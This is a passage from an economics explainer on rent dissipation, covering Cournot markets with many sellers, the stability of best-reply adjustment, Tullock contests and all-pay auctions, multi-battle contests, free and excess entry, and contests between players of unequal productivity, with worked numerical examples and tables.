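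Suppose the price is 14 − X dollars, where X is the total number of cases sold, and x cases cost a seller 10x − 0.6x² dollars. Marginal cost then falls by $1.20 with each case, while the price falls by $1. A single seller sells 5 cases at $9 each, with an average cost of $7, and earns $10. If two sellers share the market equally, each sells about 2.2 cases at an average cost of $8.67. The price rises to $9.56, and each earns about $2. With ten sellers, the price is $9.92 and each earns 7 cents. Buyers pay more while sellers earn less, because the rent is wasted on small, inefficient operations, much as crews waste it on surplus boats.

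This equal division is not very plausible. Amir notes that it is unstable under Cournot's process of successive reactions, and that in other equilibria some sellers produce nothing. In the example, one seller could bring 5 cases and the rest none, and nobody would want to change. With economies of scale this strong, a monopoly seems more likely than many small, struggling sellers.

With weaker economies of scale, the price falls as sellers join, but the combined gain of buyers and sellers eventually declines. Amir shows that even the slightest economies of scale cause this decline once there are enough sellers. The loss can be very small. If the spring-water sellers' average cost started at $2 and fell by 10 cents with each case, the combined gain would rise from about $62 with one seller to $72.90 with seven, then fall gradually towards $72.

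### Whether sellers reach the equilibrium

The limit theorems describe equilibria but not how sellers reach them. In Cournot's account, each seller chooses the best reply to what the others did last time. This process converges to equilibrium with two sellers in the spring-water market, but Palander showed in the 1930s, and Theocharis again in 1959, that it does not with more than three.

When demand is a straight line and unit cost is constant, a seller's best reply is to cut output by half a case for every extra case the rivals bring. If all n sellers are above the equilibrium by the same amount, each responds to n − 1 rivals and ends up (n − 1)/2 times as far below it. With two sellers, the gap from equilibrium therefore halves each round. With three, it stays the same size, so output swings back and forth forever, and with four it grows by half each round. Four sellers bring 2.4 cases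 each in equilibrium, but if they start at 2.6, they go to 2.1, then 2.85, then about 1.73. Eventually they alternate between bringing nothing and bringing 6 cases each, a total so large that buyers would pay nothing for it.

Market growth alone doesn't solve the problem, because in the replicated and captive markets a seller's best reply to an extra case from rivals is still to cut output by half a case. Rising marginal cost can help, since it makes sellers change their output less in response to rivals. In the replicated market with cost k × x²/2, a shared error is multiplied by −(n − 1)/(2 + kn) each round. If k is at least 1, errors die out however many sellers there are, including in the example where each seller kept $24.50. In a fixed market, the same costs only raise the number of sellers at which errors stop dying out, from 3 to 3 + k.

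*Stability of the Cournot Process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002) tested the unstable process in laboratory markets of four sellers over 40 rounds, giving participants a calculator that could find their best reply. In theory, total output should have swung between zero and 198 units. Instead, it averaged about 84 over the last 20 rounds, close to the equilibrium of 79.2, and the swings were smaller in the second half than in the first. The results were much the same in a version that prevented participants from adjusting in about a third of rounds, which should have made the market stable.

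Participants moved all the way to their best reply in only about 5 per cent of decisions. Huck and colleagues found that participants' choices looked like a mixture of best replies and imitation of the average seller. In theory, a four-seller market settles down under such a mixture as long as best replies have a weight below four fifths. The explosive process therefore describes people's behaviour poorly, although markets may settle less easily when sellers have different costs. Huck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with five such sellers, in which total output converged but individual outputs did not.

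Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, argues that the paradox comes from comparing the wrong markets, because each added seller has constant unit cost and could supply the whole market alone. Puu instead divides a fixed total capacity U among n sellers, whose costs rise without limit as they approach their capacity of U/n. Buyers spend a fixed sum R, and the industry's fixed costs are cU, where c is the marginal cost of the first unit. The equilibrium can become unstable only if cU exceeds 4R/3. But two or more sellers would lose money if cU were above 2R/3, so any equilibrium in which they make a profit is stable.

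Puu concludes that "profits are eliminated" as the number of sellers goes to infinity. That is true of each seller's profit, but the model's formula for total profit tends to

R − cU/2 − ½ × √((cU)² + 4R × cU).

If the industry's fixed costs are a quarter of what buyers spend, two sellers together keep half of R, and infinitely many still keep about 36 per cent of it. With infinitely many sellers, the price equals marginal cost, but scarce capacity keeps marginal cost well above average cost.

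## How much of a prize do many contestants spend to win it?

A single prize stays the same size as more contestants join, so their average payoff has to shrink. Whether their total profit vanishes depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning.

In a Tullock contest, player i spends x_i and wins a prize worth V with probability

x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r).

The returns exponent r measures how sharply spending raises the chance of winning. If r is 1, a player who spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win as the rival. If r is ½, the player must spend four times as much as the rival to be twice as likely to win, so spending has diminishing returns. If r is 2, a player who spends twice as much as the rival is four times as likely to win.

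Suppose a player whose chance of winning is p raises their spending x by 1 per cent. Their chance rises by about r × (1 − p) per cent, where the factor 1 − p allows for the fact that their own spending also adds to the total. In equilibrium the extra expected winnings equal the extra cost, so

r × (1 − p) × p × V = x.

With n identical players, p is 1/n. Total spending is then

r × V × (n − 1)/n,

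and each player's payoff is

(1 − r) × V/n + r × V/n².

When r is at most 1, the contest has no other equilibrium. The table compares the simplest contest, where r is 1, with the square-root contest, where r is ½, for a prize of $100.

| Contestants | r = 1: total spending | r = 1: total profit | r = 1: profit each | r = ½: total spending | r = ½: total profit | r = ½: profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
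| 2 | $50 | $50 | $25 | $25 | $75 | $37.50 |
| 4 | $75 | $25 | $6.25 | $37.50 | $62.50 | $15.63 |
| 10 | $90 | $10 | $1 | $45 | $55 | $5.50 |
| Limit | $100 | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 | $0 |

As the number of contestants grows, their total profit approaches (1 − r) × V. This limit is zero when r is 1, but when returns to spending diminish (r < 1), the contestants keep part of the prize.

Contestants keep part of the prize for much the same reason that spring owners with rising costs kept a profit. When r is ½ and there are many contestants, a player's last dollar raises their chance of winning only half as much as their average dollar does. Players stop spending when the last dollar adds a dollar to their expected winnings, so the average dollar adds two.

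Estimates such as Krueger's, which treat the whole rent as waste, would be much lower if spending on the contest had diminishing returns. If Turkish importers had competed in a contest with an r of ½, they would have spent at most 7.5 per cent of national product competing for licences worth 15 per cent.

### Returns at very low spending

Few real contests are likely to follow an exact power of spending. Cornes and Hartley therefore let player i win with probability f(x_i) divided by the sum of f for all players. The function f can take many forms, as long as it starts at zero and rises smoothly without increasing returns. Its elasticity,

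η(x) = x × f′(x)/f(x),

is the percentage by which f rises when spending rises by 1 per cent. In a Tullock contest the elasticity is r at every level of spending.

If the players are identical, the dissipation ratio in equilibrium is

(1 − 1/n) × η(X/n),

where X/n is the amount each player spends. Since total spending cannot exceed the prize, X/n tends to zero as players join. The dissipation ratio therefore tends to η(0), the elasticity at zero spending.

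If f has a finite slope at zero, it is approximately a straight line through the origin when spending is very small, so its elasticity there is one. A large enough contest then dissipates almost the whole prize, even if returns diminish sharply at higher levels of spending. If f is a square root, contestants keep half the prize because the slope at zero is infinite, which makes the first fraction of a cent extremely effective. An infinite slope does not always prevent almost full dissipation, since Cornes and Hartley note that some functions with an infinite slope also have an elasticity of one at zero.

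A tiny change to f can therefore change the limit completely. Cornes and Hartley give the example

f(x) = (x + b)^r − b^r,

with r below 1. If b is zero, the dissipation ratio tends to r, but if b is any positive amount, it tends to one. The next table applies their formula to a $100 prize with an r of ½.

| Contestants | Share of prize spent, b = 0 | Share spent, b = 1 cent | Share spent, b = $1 |
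|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 47% | 62% |
| 100 | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 68% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 87% | Over 99% |

Ten contestants spend about $4.70 each when b is one cent, so b hardly matters. With 10,000 contestants, each spends less than a cent, and f is much closer to a straight line over that range. The limit therefore depends on how the chance of winning responds to amounts smaller than any real lobbyist would spend. For a contest between ten firms, the elasticity at the amounts they spend is a better guide than the elasticity at zero.

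### Increasing returns

When r is above 1, the formula for total profit turns negative once there are enough players. This happens when r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 2 with two players, 1.5 with three, and close to 1 with many. If r is 1.5 and there are four players, the formula gives total spending of $112.50 on a $100 prize. Each player would lose about $3 on average and would do better to spend nothing, so this isn't an equilibrium. Tullock published examples of this kind in 1980, and Hillman and Samet point out that he recognised the problem.

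Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, characterized all the equilibria in which players do not randomize. Identical players may spend different amounts in such an equilibrium. When r is 1.5, two players may each spend $37.50 and expect a profit of $12.50, while everyone else stays out. A third player who also spent $37.50 would win a third of the time and lose about $4 on average, and no other amount would earn them a profit either.

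The two active players then together keep a quarter of the prize, even if thousands of others want it. Adding more potential contestants lowers the average payoff without changing what these two earn. The same contest also has an equilibrium in which three players spend $33.33 each and make no profit, so r alone does not determine how much of the rent the players keep.

If identical players all follow the same strategy, they have to randomize once r exceeds n/(n − 1). In *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, Ewerhart (2015) worked out how two players do this when r is above 2. They choose from a series of separate amounts that approach zero. When r is 2.5 and the prize is $100, each player spends $55.59 about 89 per cent of the time, $7.15 about 9 per cent of the time, and smaller amounts otherwise. Ewerhart calls anything between the two largest amounts "halfhearted" because it is too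 low to compete with a rival who spends $55.59 and unnecessarily high against one who spends very little.

At the smallest amounts in the series, a player spends almost nothing and can expect to win almost nothing. Players must expect the same profit from every amount they are willing to spend, or they would drop the less profitable ones, so the expected profit from each amount is zero. On average, the two players therefore spend the entire prize. Ewerhart's argument also works with more players. If r is 1.2, for example, six or more players who all follow the same strategy dissipate the whole prize.

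### When the highest bid wins

As r grows without limit, the Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their own bid. Hillman and Samet found that even two equal players in such an auction together spend, on average, the full value of the prize.

In their equilibrium, each player bids no more than x with probability

(x/V)^(1/(n − 1)).

The probability that all n − 1 rivals bid less than x is therefore x/V. A player who bids x wins V with that probability, so their expected winnings are x, the amount they pay. Every bid up to V earns zero on average, so players are willing to randomize.

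With two bidders and a $100 prize, every bid from $0 to $100 is equally likely, and each player bids $50 on average. With ten bidders the average falls to $10, but half of the bids are below 20 cents and about 7 per cent are above $50.

Bidders make no profit on average, but the winner usually looks profitable. With two bidders, the winning bid averages about $67 and the losing bid about $33. With very many, the winner spends about $50 on average and the losers together spend the other $50. Someone who looked only at the winners' accounts would then conclude that half the rent had survived. This gives some support to Posner's argument that much of the cost of rent seeking is hidden in failed attempts.

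Equal bidders need not all follow the same strategy here either. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, showed that the auction has infinitely many equilibria when there are three or more equal bidders. In one, two players may bid any amount up to $100, while a third bids nothing half the time and at least $25 otherwise. But in every equilibrium, each player's expected profit is zero and expected total spending equals the prize. The result for total profit is therefore more robust than in the contest with an r of 1.5, at least among equal players who are indifferent to risk.

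Contestants also spend, between them, the full value of the prize on average in a war of attrition, where whoever holds out longest wins. Hillman and Samet explain that the winner only has to match what the last rival spent before giving up, whereas the winner of an all-pay auction pays their full bid.

A minimum bid can reduce spending without leaving the bidders any profit. Suppose bidders for the $100 prize must spend at least $20 or stay out, and nobody receives the prize if everyone stays out. With two bidders, each stays out a fifth of the time, so the prize goes unclaimed in 4 per cent of contests. On average, the two together spend $96 and win prizes worth $96. As the number of bidders grows, both figures fall towards $80. The gap between average spending and the $100 prize comes from contests in which nobody bids, so it is not rent that the bidders keep.

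### Spending more than the prize is worth

In equilibrium, players together cannot spend more than the prize on average, because each can always stay out. Their total spending can still exceed the prize in a single contest, because none of them knows what the others will bid.

With two bidders in an all-pay auction, total spending exceeds the prize half the time. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated that this probability falls only to 44 per cent as the number of bidders goes to infinity. They concluded that Tullock's original analysis of over-dissipation was flawed, but that rent seekers do sometimes spend more than the prize is worth.

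Over-dissipation can be even more common when the highest bidder does not always win. In Ewerhart's example with an r of 2.5, both players spend $55.59 about 79 per cent of the time, for a total of $111.18. Spending in the other contests is low enough to bring the average total down to $100. Ewerhart found that as r approaches 2 from above, over-dissipation becomes almost certain in any one contest, though average spending still equals the prize.

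A few cases in which lobbyists spent more than a licence was worth are therefore consistent with equilibrium. Average spending above the prize across many similar contests would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

### When the number of prizes grows too

Some contests have more winners when more people take part. For instance, a research council might fund a fixed share of applications, so that twice as many applicants means twice as many grants. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models a contest with infinitely many players, of whom a fixed share s win. Each player's performance is their effort plus a random element, and the players who perform best each receive a prize worth V.

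A little extra effort matters only to players who would otherwise fall just short of the cutoff. If luck has density f and cumulative distribution F, identical players choose the effort at which

marginal cost = V × f(F⁻¹(1 − s)).

The right-hand side is the value of the prize times the density of luck at the cutoff. It depends on the share of players who win but not on the number of players.

Suppose half of all applicants win a grant worth $4,000. An effort of e costs e² thousand dollars, and luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each applicant then spends about $637 for an expected prize of $2,000, leaving an expected profit of about $1,363. This profit does not shrink as the number of applicants grows, because the number of grants grows in proportion. If the standard deviation of luck doubled, effort would improve an applicant's chances less, so each would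 spend only about $159 and keep a larger profit.

As grants become rarer, each applicant's profit can become tiny without much rent dissipation. If only one applicant in a thousand wins $4,000, each spends about 5 cents for an expected prize of $4, so together they keep almost 99 per cent of the rent. They spend so little because, in this model, an applicant who makes no effort can still win by luck, and the first bit of effort costs very little but hardly improves such a small chance.

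Azrieli and Chambers also say that over-dissipation occurs if the prize is large enough, because the ratio of costs to rents in their formula grows in proportion to V. In the example where half the applicants win, the ratio would pass one at a prize of about $12,600, but this cannot be an equilibrium because applicants would expect a loss and could avoid it by making almost no effort. The condition Azrieli and Chambers use to guarantee an equilibrium fails at a prize of about $8,300, where applicants would spend about two thirds of the rent.

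### Contests with many battles

Two players can also dissipate almost the whole prize if they compete over a long series of battles, depending on how the battles decide the winner. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies such contests, in which each battle has constant or diminishing returns to spending and whoever wins the series receives the prize.

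A best-of-three contest for $100 shows why players in a long series need not spend the full value of the prize. Suppose a player's chance of winning a battle equals their share of the spending on it. If each player wins one of the first two battles, each spends $25 on the third and expects a profit of $25. The winner of the first battle therefore has $75 at stake in the second, because winning it brings $100 and losing it leaves a position worth $25. The other player has only $25 at stake. The leader spends about $14 on the second battle and the other player about $5, after each spent about $16 on the first. Together they spend about $64 on average over the whole contest, which is more than the $50 they would spend on a single battle but well below the $100 prize.

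Economists call this the discouragement effect. A player who falls behind has little reason to keep spending, and the leader can then win cheaply.

The effect persists in a tug-of-war, where a player must get a certain number of battles ahead to win. Deng and colleagues prove that total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however large the required lead is. Under the rule used in the best-of-three example, their equations imply that a player who is one battle ahead has an 81 per cent chance of winning the next, and a player who is two ahead has a 98 per cent chance. These probabilities are the same whether the required lead is three battles or a hundred, so a small lead nearly decides the contest even when the required lead is large.

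The outcome is very different if a player must win a set number of battles in a row. A single loss then wipes out a player's run of wins and gives the rival a lead of one. The next table shows total spending under the two rules.

| Required lead, or wins in a row | Tug-of-war: share of prize spent | Consecutive wins: share of prize spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 68% |
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
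| 10 | 63% | 94% |

Deng and colleagues prove that in the consecutive-win contest, total spending approaches the whole prize as the required run of wins grows. More generally, a contest dissipates almost the whole prize if and only if each player is almost certain, at some point before it ends, to reach a position worth very little to them. A player's expected profit at the start cannot exceed the value of the positions they expect to reach later, so a player who will almost certainly pass through a nearly worthless position can expect almost no profit from the contest.

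A tug-of-war can also meet this condition if chance events sometimes return it to the start. When the required lead is large enough, even a small probability of a reset after each battle leads to almost full dissipation. Deng and colleagues compare such resets to changes in technology that reopen a market, as smartphones did when Nokia dominated the market for simpler phones. A leading firm can spend less if it expects its lead to last, but if it expects further upheavals, both it and its rival have to keep spending. The theorems cover only two players, though Deng and colleagues conjecture that they extend to larger contests.

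## What changes when players decide whether to enter?

The models above take the number of players as given. In practice, people decide whether to open a firm or prepare a bid by comparing the cost with what they expect to earn.

Suppose each player must pay an entry cost K before playing and cannot recover it. Let Π(n) be what each of n identical players earns in the game itself, before subtracting K. If Π(n) falls as n rises, players join until their number n* satisfies

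Π(n*) ≥ K > Π(n* + 1).

Under the free-entry condition, the last entrant covers the entry cost but one more would not. Polo's *Entry games and free entry equilibria* shows that each seller's profit, Π(n), falls as the number of sellers n grows in many kinds of market, including Cournot markets, markets for differentiated products and cartels. The captive market is an exception because each seller earns more as others join, so nothing stops entry.

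In the market where the margin is 100 − X dollars, each of n sellers earns (100/(n + 1))² dollars before entry costs. If the entry cost K is $100, nine sellers enter and each earns $100, so their net profit is zero. With a tenth seller, each would earn only $82.64.

Earnings rarely match the entry cost exactly, because the number of sellers must be a whole number. If K is $90, nine sellers still enter, and each keeps $10 after paying K. The amount each seller keeps is always less than the drop in its earnings if one more seller entered. With nine sellers that drop would be $17.36, so together they keep less than $157. The total kept can be much larger in a market with room for only one seller. If K is $1,200, a single seller keeps $1,300, and nobody joins because two sellers would earn only $1,111 each before paying K.

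Free entry also limits what sellers gain from a growing market. The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* show that with linear demand, n* + 1 grows with the square root of the market's size. If demand quadruples and K stays at $100, the number of sellers rises from nine to 19. Sellers still earn zero net profit, while buyers benefit because the margin falls from $10 to $5.

### Why too many sellers may enter

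Nine sellers are more than this market needs. The next table shows the gains from trade when K is $100.

| Sellers | Net profit per seller | Sellers' total net profit | Buyers' gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,250 | $3,650 |
| 3 | $525 | $1,575 | $2,813 | $4,388 |
| 4 | $300 | $1,200 | $3,200 | $4,400 |
| 5 | $178 | $889 | $3,472 | $4,361 |
| 9 | $0 | $0 | $4,050 | $4,050 |

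The combined gain is highest with four sellers. When a ninth seller enters, it sells 10 units, but the other eight reduce their sales by a total of 8.9 units, so total output rises by only 1.1 units. Those extra units are worth about $12 more to buyers than they cost to produce, yet the ninth seller spends $100 to enter. It recovers that $100 because most of its sales would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

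Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect. If q(n) is each seller's output, p is the price and MC is marginal cost, one more entrant changes the combined gain by approximately

Π(n) − K + n × (p − MC) × q′(n).

The entrant's net profit is Π(n) − K. The rest of the expression is the change in value caused by rivals adjusting their output, which is negative if the price exceeds marginal cost and entry reduces each seller's output. Since free entry continues until Π(n) − K is close to zero, the last entrants usually reduce the combined gain.

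With linear demand and constant unit cost, Mankiw and Whinston calculated that seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 when eight would be best. The losses are only 7.8 and 3.8 per cent, respectively, of the gain that would be available if entry cost nothing and the price equalled marginal cost. Amir shows that with constant unit costs, extra Cournot sellers always raise the combined gain before entry costs, so the losses come entirely from spending on entry.

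Mankiw and Whinston suggest that a government could correct excess entry with a tax, such as a licence fee. In the example, a $300 fee would cut the number of sellers from nine to four and raise $1,200. Buyers would lose $850 unless the government compensated them from the revenue. To set the right fee, the government would need to know demand and costs fairly well. Established firms could also use the argument about excess entry to keep out useful competitors.

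Because the number of sellers must be whole, a market can also end up with too few of them. If K were $3,000, nobody would enter, since a monopolist would earn only $2,500 before paying the entry cost. But buyers would gain another $1,250, so the total gain from having one seller would be $3,750, which is more than the entry cost. Mankiw and Whinston prove that under their conditions for business stealing, free entry never leaves a market more than one firm short of the best number.

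### How competition after entry affects the number of sellers

More firms enter if they expect weak competition after entry. The next table compares three kinds of competition in the same market, again with K = $100.

| What sellers do after entry | Sellers | Total net profit | Buyers' gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercut each other's prices | 1 | $2,400 | $1,250 | $3,650 |
| Choose outputs independently | 9 | $0 | $4,050 | $4,050 |
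| Form a cartel | 25 | $0 | $1,250 | $1,250 |

The cartel charges buyers the monopoly price and earns $2,500 before entry costs, however many members it has. So 25 sellers join and together spend the whole $2,500 on entry, leaving no profit. Posner assumed the same outcome for firms competing to become monopolists.

Price competition has the opposite effect. Two sellers with the same unit cost would undercut each other until the price equalled that cost, so neither could recover its entry cost. Once one seller has entered, no other follows, even if K is tiny, so free entry can leave the first with the monopoly profit. A second seller would raise the combined gain from $3,650 to $4,800 but would lose $100 by entering.

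The three markets also respond differently when entry becomes cheaper. In the Cournot market, sellers spend a total of about 100√K − K dollars on entry. If K falls from $100 to $1, the number of sellers rises from nine to 99, but their total spending on entry falls from $900 to $99. If K is one cent, 999 sellers spend a total of about $10. Excess entry can therefore involve many sellers and still waste very little. Mankiw and Whinston show that the waste disappears as K approaches zero if the price approaches marginal cost as sellers join. In the cartel, the price never falls, so sellers still spend a total of about $2,500 on entry however low K is.

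### When entry is not excessive

Business stealing harms the market as a whole only if the sales that rivals lose were worth more than they cost to produce. If sellers take the price as given after entering, the price equals marginal cost and the right number enter, apart from rounding to a whole number. The same is true if an entrant does not change its rivals' output. If an entrant leads its rivals to sell more, too few sellers enter. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, show that business stealing still leads to excess entry when production has limited economies of scale.

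Entry may also be too low when sellers offer different products. Suppose someone opens a town's first Thai restaurant. Some customers come from other restaurants, but many would have paid more for Thai food than the new restaurant charges. When deciding whether to open, the owner ignores both the rivals' losses and the customers' gain beyond what they pay. Entry can be too high or too low, depending on which is larger. Polo notes that too few firms enter in Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz's model of product variety. Economists have tried to measure this balance in real markets, including 135 American metropolitan markets in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*.

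Shared ownership can discourage entry too. If the same investors own parts of several firms, each firm has less reason to take customers from the others. *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) finds that more overlap in ownership usually reduces competition and entry, and can leave a market with too few firms.

### How entry costs use up the rest of a prize

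When spending has diminishing returns, contests have the same problem as the cartel, because players keep part of the prize and this attracts more contestants.

Cornes and Hartley model potential contestants who decide in turn whether to pay an entry fee K and then compete. Let X(n) be total spending in the contest itself when n players enter. Before fees, each contestant receives (V − X(n))/n, so the free-entry condition is

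(V − X(n))/n ≥ K > (V − X(n + 1))/(n + 1).

The left-hand inequality implies that contest spending and fees together cannot exceed the prize. Rearranging the right-hand one gives

X(n) + n × K > V − K − (X(n + 1) − X(n)).

When K is small, many players enter, and one more would hardly change total spending. Both amounts subtracted from V on the right are then close to zero, so contest spending and fees together use up almost the whole prize.

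The next table applies the condition to a prize of $100.

| Entry fee | r = 1: contestants | r = 1: contest spending | r = 1: total fees | r = ½: contestants | r = ½: contest spending | r = ½: total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 | $66.67 | $30 | 5 | $40 | $50 |
| $1 | 10 | $90 | $10 | 50 | $49 | $50 |
| 1 cent | 100 | $99 | $1 | 5,000 | $49.99 | $50 |

When r is 1, total entry fees approach zero as the fee does, much as entry spending does in the Cournot market. When r is ½, total fees stay at about half the prize because halving the fee roughly doubles the number of contestants.

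When entry fees are small, the total loss in a very large contest also no longer depends on how a player's chance of winning responds to tiny amounts spent in the contest. That response determines only how players divide their spending between entry fees and the contest itself.

Fees can matter even more when there are few contestants. Suppose r is 1 and K is just under a quarter of the prize. Two players enter, and together they spend half the prize on the contest and almost half on fees. They keep almost none of the rent, but counting only the contest spending would suggest that they keep half.

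Cornes and Hartley use the same reasoning to estimate entry costs from the number of contestants. If r is ½ and four players compete for $100, they spend a total of $37.50 on the contest. A fifth player would have netted $12 before the entry fee, so if the fee kept that player out, it must be more than $12. Including the four entrants' fees, which total more than $48, raises the dissipation ratio from 37.5 per cent to at least 85.5 per cent. When r is 1, the ratio rises from 75 to at least 91 per cent.

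This estimate is valid only if the entry cost kept the fifth player out. If a law allowed only four firms to compete, they might pay almost no fees and keep 62.5 per cent of the prize. Also, fees paid to a government are a transfer, not waste.

Counting entry costs could bring estimates of waste back towards the full rent. If anyone could have cheaply joined a square-root contest for Turkish import licences, the cost of setting up extra import firms might have used up most of the rent left over from the contest.

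### When players cannot coordinate their entry

Identical players who decide at the same time may not know who will enter. Suppose two firms must each decide whether to pay $100 to enter the market with fierce price competition. A firm that enters alone makes a net profit of $2,400, but if both enter, each loses $100. If they follow the same strategy, each enters 96 per cent of the time. An entrant then has a 4 per cent chance of earning $2,500, so its expected revenue is $100, which equals the cost of entry. Expected profit is therefore zero, and one of the firms can count on the monopoly profit in the earlier example only if they can settle which of them will enter.

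In contests, random entry can cause total spending to fall as the number of potential contestants grows. *Contests with endogenous entry* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2015) studies identical players who pay a fixed cost to enter and then choose their spending without knowing how many others have entered. Suppose the prize is $100, entry costs $20 and r is 1. With two potential contestants, both enter and spend $50 in total on the contest. With three, each enters about 78 per cent of the time, and their average total spending is $52. With four, the average is slightly below $50, and with very many it falls to about $43.

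Jia and Sun (2021) show in *The optimal entry fee-prize ratio in Tullock contests* that each player is less likely to enter when there are more potential contestants. As this pool grows, the number who enter approaches a Poisson distribution, which describes how many of a large number of unlikely events occur. In the example, an average of about 2.4 players enter when the pool is very large, and nobody enters almost a tenth of the time. Fu and colleagues conclude that organisers who want the highest total spending should generally limit the number of potential contestants.

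Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007), in *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, found a similar effect without a separate entry cost when r exceeds N/(N − 1), where N is the number of potential contestants. Identical players then have to randomize between staying out and spending a fixed amount. They expect to break even, so their average total spending equals the value of the prize times the probability that at least one of them enters.

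If r is 2 and the prize is $100, two players always enter and spend $100 in total. With three players, each enters 75 per cent of the time and spends $43.75 when they do, so total spending averages about $98. As the number of potential players goes to infinity, that average falls to about $92.

This equilibrium requires a minimum outlay. With three players, each has about a 6 per cent chance that neither rival enters, so a player who could enter for a few cents would profit on average. To prevent this, the minimum must be at least about $9. Higher values of r can reduce total spending further but require a higher minimum. If r is 10, two players together spend only about $56 on average, but the minimum must be at least about $78.

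Whether the lower spending benefits society depends on the prize. Society may lose nothing if nobody applies for a monopoly licence, but if nobody pursues a useful invention, it loses what Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call a "lost treasure". When the invention is worth as much to society as to its inventor, the expected loss exactly offsets the saving in players' spending.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage entry into socially harmful contests, because more potential rivals would reduce total spending. The numerical example only weakly supports this advice. Even an unlimited pool of potential rivals reduces spending by 8 per cent, and the reduction disappears if players enter one after another, because two would enter and spend the whole prize.

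In all these equilibria, players' combined spending on entry and competition cannot exceed the prize on average. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* (2018) shows that it can, even when spending has diminishing returns, if players adopt strategies that do well relative to their rivals even when those strategies lose money. These players enter more often and spend more than in a Nash equilibrium.

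## What if players differ in ability, caution or confidence?

Most of the results so far assume identical players who care only about their average profit. In practice, an experienced lobbyist gets more for a dollar than a beginner, and some firms take gambles that others refuse. These differences can let some players keep part of the rent no matter how many rivals they face, but usually only if few players share the advantage.

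### Finding the equilibrium when players differ

When players are identical, one equation gives the action they all choose, but when a hundred players all differ, there are a hundred equations to solve together, because each player's best reply depends on what the other 99 do. *Disguised Aggregative Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) describes a shortcut for games in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and the aggregate of all players' actions.

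Suppose total spending in the simplest contest for $100 is $60. If one player spends $24, the rivals spend $36, and $24 is the best reply to $36. No other amount is a best reply when the total is $60, so this player's share must be 40 per cent. Two such players would account for only 80 per cent of the $60, so their equilibrium total must be lower, while three would account for 120 per cent, so theirs must be higher. A share function gives a player's share for every possible total, and the equilibrium is the total at which all the players' shares add up to 100 per cent. Finding it takes a single equation, however many players there are.

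Now let players differ in productivity. Suppose each dollar buys player i a_i lottery tickets, and Y is the total number of tickets. Player i's share of the tickets, which is also their chance of winning, is

s_i(Y) = 1 − Y/(a_i × V),

or zero once Y reaches a_i × V. Cornes and Hartley call a_i × V the player's dropout value, because with that many tickets already in play even the first dollar would not pay for itself. Below that value, the player spends s_i × (1 − s_i) × V and has an expected profit of s_i² × V.

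Suppose two players buy lottery tickets for a $100 prize, and a dollar buys two tickets for the stronger player but only one for the weaker. In equilibrium they buy about 67 tickets in total, and the stronger player has a two-thirds chance of winning. Each spends $22.22, so together they dissipate 44 per cent of the prize, compared with 50 per cent if they were equal. The wider the gap between them, the less they spend, because the weaker player has little chance of winning and the stronger one can win without spending much.

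### One strong player among many weaker ones

Cornes and Hartley also analyse a contest between one player with productivity a₂ and n − 1 players with a lower productivity a₁. Let q be a₁/a₂. As weaker players join, each one's share tends to zero, so the number of tickets approaches their dropout value, a₁ × V. At that total the strong player's share is 1 − q. The strong player therefore spends q(1 − q)V and keeps (1 − q)²V. The weaker players together win with probability q and spend qV, which is everything they can expect to win. The dissipation ratio tends to

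q + q(1 − q) = (2 − q)q.

If the strong player is twice as productive as the others, the dissipation ratio is 75 per cent, and the strong player keeps the other 25 per cent of the prize. If the strong player is ten times as productive, the ratio is only 19 per cent. The table shows expected profits for a prize of $100.

| Weaker rivals | Twice as productive: strong player's profit | Rivals' total profit | Ten times as productive: strong player's profit | Rivals' total profit |
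|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $44.44 | $11.11 | $82.64 | $0.83 |
| 9 | $27.70 | $2.49 | $81.20 | $0.11 |
| 99 | $25.25 | $0.25 | $81.02 | $0.01 |
| Limit | $25 | $0 | $81 | $0 |

The average payoff still tends to zero, but total profit does not. The strong player keeps an efficiency rent, a return on an ability that rivals cannot copy. If the ability belonged to a lobbyist whom any contestant could hire, the lobbyist could charge up to $25 in the first case, much as the owners of springs could charge sellers to use them.

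The efficiency rent also depends on how much the first dollar rivals spend improves their chances of winning. In a square-root contest, weaker players never drop out. A player who is ten times as productive as the others is about as likely to win as a hundred of them combined, so against 10,000 of them that player wins only about 1 per cent of the time. The contestants as a group still keep about half the prize, but the strong player gets very little of it.

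### When strong players are numerous

Suppose several players are twice as productive as the rest. Two of them are enough to push the number of tickets up to the weaker players' dropout value, so the weaker players stay out and the two strong players keep $25 each. Their total profit of $50 is twice the total when one strong player faced a crowd of weaker ones. But because the remaining players are equally strong, total profit falls as their number grows, to $10 with ten strong players and $1 with a hundred.

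In general, the weaker players drop out once there are at least 1/(1 − q) strong ones. If the strong players' advantage is 10 per cent, this takes eleven strong players. Cornes and Hartley prove that if the first dollar has a limited effect for everyone, and the number of players of the most productive type grows indefinitely, the contest dissipates the whole prize in the limit, however many weaker players there are.

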